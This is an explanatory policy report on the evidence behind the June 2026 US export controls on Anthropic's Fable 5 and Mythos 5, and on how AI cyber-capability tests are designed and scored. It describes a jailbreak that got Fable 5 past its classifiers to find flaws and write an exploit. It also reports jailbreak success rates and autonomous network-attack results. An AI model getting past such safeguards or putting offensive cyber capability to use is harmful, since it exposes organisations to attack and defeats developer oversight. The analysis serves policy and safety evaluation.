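# Government and developer standards of evidence in national-security decisions about AI models

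## What is decided, by whom, and what an evidentiary standard consists of

In June 2026 the United States government and the AI developer Anthropic both examined a finding by researchers at Amazon, who had got one of Anthropic's new models to do security work that it should have refused. The government thought the finding was grounds for withdrawing the model, but Anthropic considered the work routine and defensive, of a kind that other models already did every day.

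The dispute concerned a national-security determination, a type of decision that is new to AI. In such a determination, officials find that a model, a product or a company poses a security risk that justifies a restriction. Governments have long controlled goods with both civilian and military uses, and the Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compares advanced AI models to sensors, lasers and avionics. Unlike a laser, which must be shipped, a model reaches its users over the internet and may have a great many of them abroad before officials make a finding. According to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, the June order was the first time the US government used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

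### What a determination can do

That order used export law to require Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national use two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under the "deemed export" standard, giving a foreign national access to a model inside the United States counts as exporting it, so the order covered even Anthropic's own non-American staff (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*).

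Officials can also limit a model's customers or delay its release, and they may not need an order to do so. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was opening its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Official approval for a broad launch was reported on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that no company could treat such a request as optional two weeks after the order against Anthropic.

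The government can also exclude a supplier. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which kept the company's models out of the armed forces and contractors' work for the Pentagon. The label applied to the company and resulted from a dispute over contract terms rather than a test of any model. Anthropic has challenged it in court.

An order to restrict a model leaves a document that somebody can contest, whereas a developer that agrees to a request may never learn what finding it was based on. Five US senators raised this issue in a letter that Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published in August, asking what legal authority the administration relies on when it tells a company, "formally or informally", to change a model.

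### The bodies involved

Several American offices make these decisions. The Department of Commerce can restrict exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the detailed rules and can withdraw them. In May 2025, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, BIS rescinded a rule that would have created a control category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. The June 2026 letter came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

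Commerce also has a small testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within its standards institute, NIST. Lutnick set it up in June 2025 to replace the US AI Safety Institute. Its duties, listed on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, do not include restricting models. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also runs a taskforce on testing, which NIST reports had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

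The long name on that web page is recent. It follows President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "super intelligence", described in Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026). The June documents still use "CAISI". The reporting lines have also changed. In October 2026, The Information reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House because coordination with Commerce had been poor, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November, staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Results may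 now reach decision-makers sooner, but testers are a weaker check on a decision when they report to the people making it.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, handles the classified side. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, printed in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models have cyber abilities above a secret threshold. The order calls these "covered frontier models". The director must consult several others, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House, and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that defends civilian government networks. In the Federation of American Scientists'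 *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu argues that consultation is a weak check because one official both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, and nobody outside is placed to catch an error.

In practice, people outside this circle have also taken the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent headed the response to Anthropic's Mythos models, largely out of concern for the financial system, and in October 2026 Trump made the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, his "AI czar" to coordinate federal efforts.

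The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government testing body, helped test Fable 5 before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A foreign institute has no authority over a US decision, but it can supply a result that comes from neither the developer nor the agency proposing the restriction.

### What a model can do, and whether its safeguards hold

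A model is the trained AI system, which takes in a request and produces text, code or actions. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, restricting who has access, and monitoring what users do. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share one underlying model but have different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of partners for defensive security work.

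Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look harmful. The classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to also block many requests that are probably innocent. These extra blocked requests form a buffer, so a prompt that barely gets past the classifiers will usually have reached something in the buffer rather than the dangerous material.

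A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful ones. Developers and governments look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Anthropic reports that red-teamers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release and found no universal jailbreak. Uplift is the help a model gives an attacker beyond what existing tools offer, so a model provides little uplift if it explains a flaw already described in standard security manuals.

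Testing of this kind can support two claims that are easily confused. The first is about capability, meaning what the model can do without safeguards. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, the forerunner of both models, had found vulnerabilities in all operating systems and all browsers (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*). The second is about safeguards, meaning whether someone using the public version can access that capability. Testers examine this by attacking the public version. One successful attack proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but not how much of the capability can be accessed that way.

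Serious misuse by the public requires both a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could materially help to cause serious harm, and a way to reach it. In June the government emphasized the capability, and Anthropic emphasized what could be reached. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official told reporters that other models were no national-security threat because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. The strongest version of the government's case is that if the model behind the safeguards is as powerful as its maker believes, any working bypass is alarming, since nobody can be sure what else it will expose. Anthropic argued that weaker models could do everything the bypass had actually exposed. Both could be right. The model's power does not prove that this bypass reached its dangerous capabilities, but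 a later bypass might expose more even if this one exposed little.

The distinction also affects what counts as an adequate remedy. Anthropic trained a new classifier against Amazon's technique within the eighteen days the order lasted. A classifier does not remove the capability from the underlying model, so it cannot fully resolve an objection to the capability itself.

### Five parts of an evidentiary standard

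An evidentiary standard is the set of rules, written or unwritten, for what evidence is good enough to justify a restriction. The American rules for AI models are mostly not public. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Even an unwritten standard has to settle five matters, if only by default.

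An evidentiary standard must specify what the evidence has to show. The senators asked the administration how it would distinguish isolated jailbreaks, flaws that a developer can fix, and capabilities that create unacceptable risk. For example, if a tester finds one prompt that makes a model list the weak points in one program, that proves an isolated jailbreak, but it is nowhere near enough to prove that the model would let a criminal gang break into a bank.

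Another part of the standard is the comparison baseline, the state of affairs against which officials measure the danger. When Anthropic repeated the work in Amazon's report with other models, it found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model that Anthropic tried could do this too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Fable 5 gave an attacker some help compared with having no AI at all, but no more than those other models did. Anthropic ran the test itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but it named the models, so anyone who has Amazon's report can repeat the comparison.

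The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. After Mythos appeared, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, proposed that developers prove their models safe before release, as drug companies must for the Food and Drug Administration. Lawfare cites the proposal as a case of near overreach. Under Hassett's rule, a developer with inconclusive tests would have to keep its model off the market, whereas if the government bore the burden, the model could be sold until the government showed a reason to remove it. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, walked the proposal back the same evening, according to AEI's *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game*.

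People who agree on who must prove what can still disagree about the degree of proof, or how convincing the evidence has to be. Anthropic reports that its new classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. According to press accounts in June, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Herrera and Nolan note that many security experts think no known method can achieve this. A demand for certainty would therefore fail every model on the market. However, the 99% figure covers only one known technique, and the block rate for attacks that nobody has tried yet is unknown.

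Disclosure, finally, is how much of the evidence the other side sees. The executive order has the NSA share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not hear of them, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out. A company could then find its model on the wrong side of the threshold with no score or test method to dispute.

These choices affect one another. A developer that has not seen the finding cannot show that weaker models reproduce it, so disclosure rules can determine the outcome of a dispute about the baseline. A pause of a few days is also easier to justify on thin evidence than a ban with no end date.

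Even with goodwill on both sides, a government and a developer would start with different views of how much evidence is enough. Officials have a duty to protect the whole country, while a company also has obligations to its customers and investors. If officials wrongly leave a model on sale, the result may be an attack that nobody can undo, whereas wrongly withdrawing it immediately harms the developer and its users. The government may also have intelligence about attackers that it will not share, while the developer knows its own model, safeguards and usage records better than any outside tester can.

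## The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 export controls of June 2026

Anthropic and the US government were arguing about access to Mythos before Fable 5 came out. Since April, Anthropic had let selected organisations use Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. It began with 12 American technology and financial firms, then added about 40 more US software companies. According to Herrera and Nolan, who draw partly on reporting by the Washington Post, the administration then approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas. It later learned from Anthropic that the company had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Other press accounts suggested that this was SK Telecom, and SK denied any link to China.

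Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company's access. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it first threatened export controls over this episode, but a source close to Anthropic said the company acted without any such threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. If so, some officials already wanted export controls before Amazon's finding gave them something concrete to cite.

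### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5 to a few partners, on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the launch several times in advance. A source close to the company told Axios that officials did not object, while Anthropic says that they explicitly approved the release. The government had no settled procedure for approving a model then, and President Trump had signed the executive order on voluntary testing only a week earlier. According to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case.

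Within two days of the release, researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors with at least $13 billion in the company, told Anthropic first.

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House and then with Treasury Secretary Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy brought it up during a call about something else. However, a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback (*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, 2026). Amazon declined to give details. Jassy also told Bessent that he worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, but the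 order that followed covered only Anthropic's.

At least five other companies contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. Fox Business reported that these companies had also found a workaround, but Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak. The press accounts do not name the companies or describe their evidence, so it is hard to tell whether they had confirmed Amazon's finding or only shared its concern.

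On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Susie Wiles and other senior officials met to decide what to do. A White House official told Politico that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt that it had "proof". Politico's account does not include what the NSA examined, whether it repeated Amazon's work, or what it concluded. Proof that Amazon's technique worked, which Anthropic never denied, would not have settled whether the technique exposed anything dangerous. If the Post is right that the NSA had already been pressing for controls, the NSA was not a neutral reviewer.

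Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. A senior White House official described hours of "begging" the company to cooperate that afternoon. Both accounts could be partly true, because the deadline would have expired at about 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the order arrived, which left time for more talks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with about half a dozen senior officials. He argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than one that removed all the safeguards. According to Politico's sources, he asked for more time and information but would not commit to withdrawing the model, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

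Lutnick's letter, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., set out the licence requirement and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Reuters and Bloomberg both saw the letter. According to the Reuters report, published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. The Bloomberg report, published in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), notes that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Together, the reports suggest that he named a danger without giving evidence for it.

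Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

### The government's case

The fullest public defence of the order came the next day from David Sacks, a former White House AI czar who now co-chairs the President's council of science and technology advisers. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the start of his statement. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate Fable from Mythos. He said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" issued the order when Amodei refused. He added that the government wanted to lift the restriction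 as soon as Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Sacks said this was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is second-hand, though from a well-placed source.

Officials based much of their reasoning on what Anthropic had told them. In April, the company had held Mythos back because it thought the model could do great damage in the wrong hands, and White House officials had heard Amodei compare the dangers of its technology to a nuclear bomb. Officials reasoned that if Fable 5's guardrails failed, the public would have Mythos. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon can hardly be minor. On this view, it was alarming that outside researchers needed only two days to find a bypass, even if what they got was modest. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Amazon's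 work convinced officials that jailbreaks exposing much more were imminent.

That worry is reasonable even if Amazon found nothing terrible. But some of the government's defenders claimed more. Fox Business reported that the workaround opened the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Axios' sources spoke of access to "portions" of Mythos, and according to Quartz (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's scientists could "partially" bypass the safeguards. Full access would have been an emergency by Anthropic's own standards, but partial access might mean anything from a dangerous exploit to a routine code review.

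Officials also objected to Anthropic's behavior. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding had led to the controls, and another told Axios that it knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic did know this, and wrote at launch that some jailbreaks were probably unavoidable, for its own models and everyone else's. It considered this a frank statement of the state of the art and had built several layers of protection to allow for it. An official who had just heard that the first layer had a flaw could read the same statement as an admission. People familiar with the government's thinking told Politico and Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the problem instead of dismissing it as isolated.

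It is less clear what would have satisfied officials in the first few days. The press reported a demand for guardrails that nobody could bypass, but a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that a change of attitude at Anthropic might be enough even without perfect guardrails. A change of attitude would be far easier to achieve, but it would not make the model safer.

Suspected Chinese access to Mythos is another possible motive for the order, but it is harder to assess. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said that the order resulted partly from suspicions that a China-linked group had obtained access to the model. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how the White House had learned of it. Anthropic responded that officials had never raised Chinese access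 when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls. The suspicion would fit the letter's concern with foreign military intelligence better than Amazon's finding does, but a new classifier for Fable 5 would do little about a leak from a Mythos partner.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, gave Congress a more formal explanation. He testified that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order, which he said the law did not require. His answers did not make clear whether CAISI had examined the bypass before or after the letter went out.

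### Anthropic's reply and its tests

In its statement on the evening of 12 June, Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details and that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Amazon had already told the company about the technique, and Anthropic wrote in the same statement that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. But it lacked the government's assessment of that report, so it did not know why officials thought the finding dangerous or what the NSA had made of it. Anthropic could argue about Amazon's results but had to guess what officials had concluded from them.

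Anthropic also cited thousands of hours of testing before launch, in which the US government took part. The company said the tests showed that Fable 5's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any model already on the market. The government's participation makes it harder to argue that Anthropic kept officials away from the safeguards. But the number of hours is weak evidence that the safeguards would resist any particular attack, and Amazon found its technique soon after the testing ended.

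Anthropic says the technique only got past the blocks it places on harmless requests as a precaution. On 12 June it described the flaws as few, minor, already known and relatively simple. In a post on 30 June it added that Fable 5 had also written a demonstration exploit, and called the episode a "borderline case" that involved only routine defensive work. The later description is a little less dismissive, but in both Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos special.

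To support this, Anthropic relied on its tests of other models. Of the "many less capable models" that found the same flaws, it names three: its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It lists all eight models that reproduced the demonstration exploit:

- five more Claude models besides Fable 5: Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8
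- OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5
- Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

The exploit result is the stronger of the two, because every model Anthropic tested succeeded. It is also more relevant, because writing an exploit is closer to an attack than spotting a flaw. Anthropic says only that "many" models found the flaws, so some may have failed, and it does not name any that did. It also does not report how many attempts each model needed, and a model that succeeds once in fifty tries is less useful to an attacker than one that succeeds every time. But Kimi K2.7 is on both lists, which is awkward for the government because a foreign attacker could get this particular help from a Chinese model that the order did not cover.

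Officials had heard a version of this argument on 12 June and were not persuaded, because they were judging the danger by what the model could do without its guardrails rather than by the outputs that had got past them.

### What outside experts made of it

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, wrote in its *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. She had read it because Anthropic privately asked for her opinion. She is well qualified to judge it because she helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

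According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Testing with known or planted flaws is a fair way to check whether a safeguard holds, but it does little to measure the ability that made Mythos frightening, which was finding serious flaws that nobody knew about. She also reported that the researchers did several steps by hand to turn the model's output into scripts for testing repairs.

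Those scripts may help explain why people read the same report so differently. Defenders who have repaired a flaw may test the repair by trying to trigger the flaw again, and code written for that purpose can look very much like code written for an attack. Moussouris saw the ordinary cycle of finding, fixing and testing that defenders go through every day. An official could agree with Moussouris about what the code could do and still see a model that had produced an exploit when it was supposed to refuse cyber work.

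Moussouris concluded that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was partly right. Anthropic found a way to block the technique, but the block also caused more refusals of harmless work.

On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, sent an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross. Dawn reports that they supported Anthropic's position and asked for an end to the restrictions. Moussouris, who signed the letter, wrote that they also wanted the government to re-examine the analysis behind the order. She acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report. The letter is therefore good evidence that many defenders thought the order would hurt their work, but not evidence for or against the finding. Some signatories' employers also stood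 to lose from the order. Nvidia, for example, had access to Mythos through Glasswing.

### How the controls ended

Talks began on Saturday 13 June, when Lutnick and Cairncross spoke with Anthropic's co-founder and chief compute officer, Tom Brown, and its head of public policy, Sarah Heck. Senior technical staff flew to Washington and met Commerce Department officials on Monday. Those meetings had ended in an impasse by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a joint way of judging how dangerous future jailbreaks were.

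Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that it could release the model to "certain trusted partners". Anthropic described them as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but a short list of approved organisations is much easier to control than the general public. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, could not establish what Anthropic had done to satisfy officials.

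On 27 June, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to agree with other agencies that Fable 5 was safe to return. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. He wrote on X that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. That wording describes a licensing system, but the executive order had set up only a voluntary one.

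The main technical change was the new classifier. Anthropic reports that in the very few cases where Amazon's technique still gets past it, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. The classifier also wrongly flags more legitimate requests during routine coding and debugging. Because Anthropic needed time to train it, withdrawing the model was probably the only option under "fix or withdraw" that the company could have carried out in 90 minutes on 12 June.

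CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic's announcement, agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had a strong incentive to quote the most favourable part of their verdict. If its account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of protections that other officials had described as failing. Both views could be right, since safeguards can be extraordinarily strong and still not strong enough for a model like Mythos.

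The government also obtained promises that went well beyond Amazon's technique. According to a letter seen by Reuters and described by Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick listed three things that Anthropic had agreed to do:

- look for security risks proactively and address them
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
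- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Sobhan's account does not include a requirement that the safeguards be impossible to bypass, and a classifier that works in over 99% of cases would not have met that requirement. Either officials had dropped the demand or it had never been as firm as the press suggested.

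Anthropic promised designated government partners more early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for rating jailbreaks, which later became the CJS scale.

Lutnick said he ended the controls because of a BIS evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means goods reaching someone who should not have them, which matches the concern about foreign military intelligence in his first letter. The government therefore based both the start and the end of the order on who might obtain the models, while almost all the public argument, and the main technical fix, concerned a jailbreak. The two issues are connected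 because a foreign agency could use a jailbreak on a public model. But nobody outside the government can see how BIS weighed that risk on 12 June, or how much the new classifier had reduced it by 30 June.

Fortune (2026) described the result as a return to the status quo before the order. This is roughly true for users of Fable 5, apart from the extra refusals, but less true of Mythos 5, which had returned to some US organisations while Anthropic was still negotiating over its other domestic and international partners. Anthropic also now had an agreement covering its future models, and its competitors had seen what the government was prepared to do. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

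### What each side asserted

| Assertion | Who made it | Evidence offered | Can the public check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bypass opened up Mythos's cyber abilities, in part or in full | Officials and people familiar with their thinking, in Axios and Fox Business | Amazon's report, the NSA's reported view and calls from five other companies | Not without Amazon's report and the NSA's assessment |
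| The bypass exposed only routine work that weaker models can also do | Anthropic | Its own tests of eight named models, and Moussouris's reading of Amazon's report | Partly: anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests |
| Anthropic refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model | Sacks, in Tom's Hardware | His conversations with people inside and outside government | No: it depends on private phone calls |
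| Anthropic had 90 minutes and no details, and never refused to fix anything | People close to Anthropic, in Politico and Fox Business | Their accounts of the same calls | No, although reporters who saw the later letter confirm that it gave no basis for the restrictions |
| The government approved the release of Fable 5 | Anthropic, in Axios | Its discussions with officials before launch | No |
| Foreign military intelligence might use the models | Lutnick, in the letter described by Dawn | None reported from the letter | No |
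| The order resulted from the government's own evaluation | Kessler, in S&P Global | His testimony to Congress | Not without the evaluation |
| Testers found no universal jailbreak in thousands of hours | Anthropic | Tests by its staff, the US government, the UK AISI and private organisations | Partly: outside researchers can attack Fable 5 themselves |
| The new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | Its own figure; it also reports that CAISI tested the new safeguards | Only by someone who knows the technique |

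## How test conditions change what is found

Anthropic listed eight models that had reproduced the exploit in Amazon's report, but did not say how many tries each had needed. Such details can determine what a test appears to prove. Testers call it elicitation when they try to draw out everything a model can do, through better tools, different prompts, repeated attempts or expert help. A government tester who worries about hostile intelligence agencies has good reason to draw out as much as possible, while a developer may care more about what an ordinary customer will get from the product. The two can therefore honestly report very different results for the same model.

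### Building a capability test

Testers start by choosing a version of the model. Developers save many versions, called checkpoints, during training, and these can differ a lot. The UK AISI ran two checkpoints of Mythos Preview through "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a company network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the earlier one completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Anthropic also gave the newer checkpoint to its partners. A developer would want testers to use the version customers will get, but an official might want them to use the strongest existing version, since a spy could steal it.

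Testers must also decide whether to leave a model's safeguards on. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It is fair for a developer to test with safeguards on, because that is the product it sells, and for a government to test with them off, because somebody may one day get past them. The choice hardly matters for models whose safeguards are already easy to get past. One example is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu that anyone can download. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, and reported that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own models, so independent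 replication would be useful.

A model needs software around it, known as a scaffold or harness, to run commands and read the results. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the defence consultancy Booz Allen, argues that testing models in isolation "materially understates the risk", because attackers use the whole system. Booz Allen has services to sell, but the point is sound. A developer might prefer a plain scaffold that it has used for years, because then any change in the score comes from the model. A government tester might instead build the best scaffold that a well-funded attacker could build.

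Expert help raises a similar problem. If a specialist suggests a new approach whenever the model gets stuck, the result is closer to what a skilled hacking team could achieve, and it is harder to tell how much of the work the model did.

The budget limits how much computing the model can use on each attempt. Testers usually measure it in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. When AISI compared seven models on two simulated networks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no special skill to get these gains. A developer might test with a typical user's budget, but a foreign state can pay for far more computing.

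Giving each model the same number of attempts can mislead when prices differ. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, one 100-million-token run cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run.

The results also depend on the target. One target, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. A developer might choose a public set of problems because outsiders can repeat the test. Officials might want a copy of a real power company's network, which they could not show to the developer.

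Finally, the result depends on how testers score repeated runs. With 10 million tokens, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps on The Last Ones, while the best single run in AISI's study completed 22. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 passed 3 of 13 scenarios in tests by the security testing firm Irregular, which counted any scenario the model completed "at least once". An official who fears a single successful attack will care about the best run, while a developer who wants to know how reliably the model works will care about the average.

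Testers do not always make these choices deliberately. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), which analysed the design of many evaluations, notes that an evaluation may omit elements such as special prompting techniques. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell what the testers left out.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model has a chance p of succeeding each time it tries a task. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

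1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 2% chance per attempt, ten attempts give 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. A hundred attempts give about 87%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 20% | 89% | almost 100% |

A developer and a government could truthfully report success rates of 2% and 87%, respectively, for this same model. The table also shows that when the chance of success is small, making ten times as many attempts helps about as much as using a model that is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt. At AISI's prices, an attacker with $85 could run DeepSeek 71 times and, with a 2% chance per run, would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once.

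Which figure is more useful depends on what happens when an attempt fails. An attacker looking for flaws in their own copy of a program can fail repeatedly and pay only for the computing, but one breaking into a live network may set off an alarm on the second attempt.

The formula can also overstate how much additional attempts help. Suppose a model scores 2% on a set of 100 tasks because it always solves two of them and never solves the other 98. More attempts will not raise its score. To use the formula properly, a reader needs the success rate for each task as well as the number of attempts.

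A persistent attacker would probably get past Astra's refusals more than 8.5% of the time, but less often than if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working. With independent attempts, at least one in ten would succeed about 59% of the time. OpenAI's 91.5% is an average over many requests, some of which may never work, and the company also monitors accounts and refuses more requests from those it considers risky.

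### The UK range tests of December 2026

The UK institute published its hardest test so far on 1 December 2026. It used a cyber range, a simulated network that a model must attack on its own. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) tested whether models could find and exploit a way into a well-designed company network that, unlike earlier ranges, had no deliberately planted route.

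The range, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately managed groups of Windows systems, for corporate work, administration and research. Each model started on a machine outside these groups, with a network connection but no login. Its task was to take control of the research systems by recovering the password hash of their main administrator, and AISI gave it nothing beyond this objective. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and on Windows an attacker can often use it instead of the password.

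GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Many headlines cited the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

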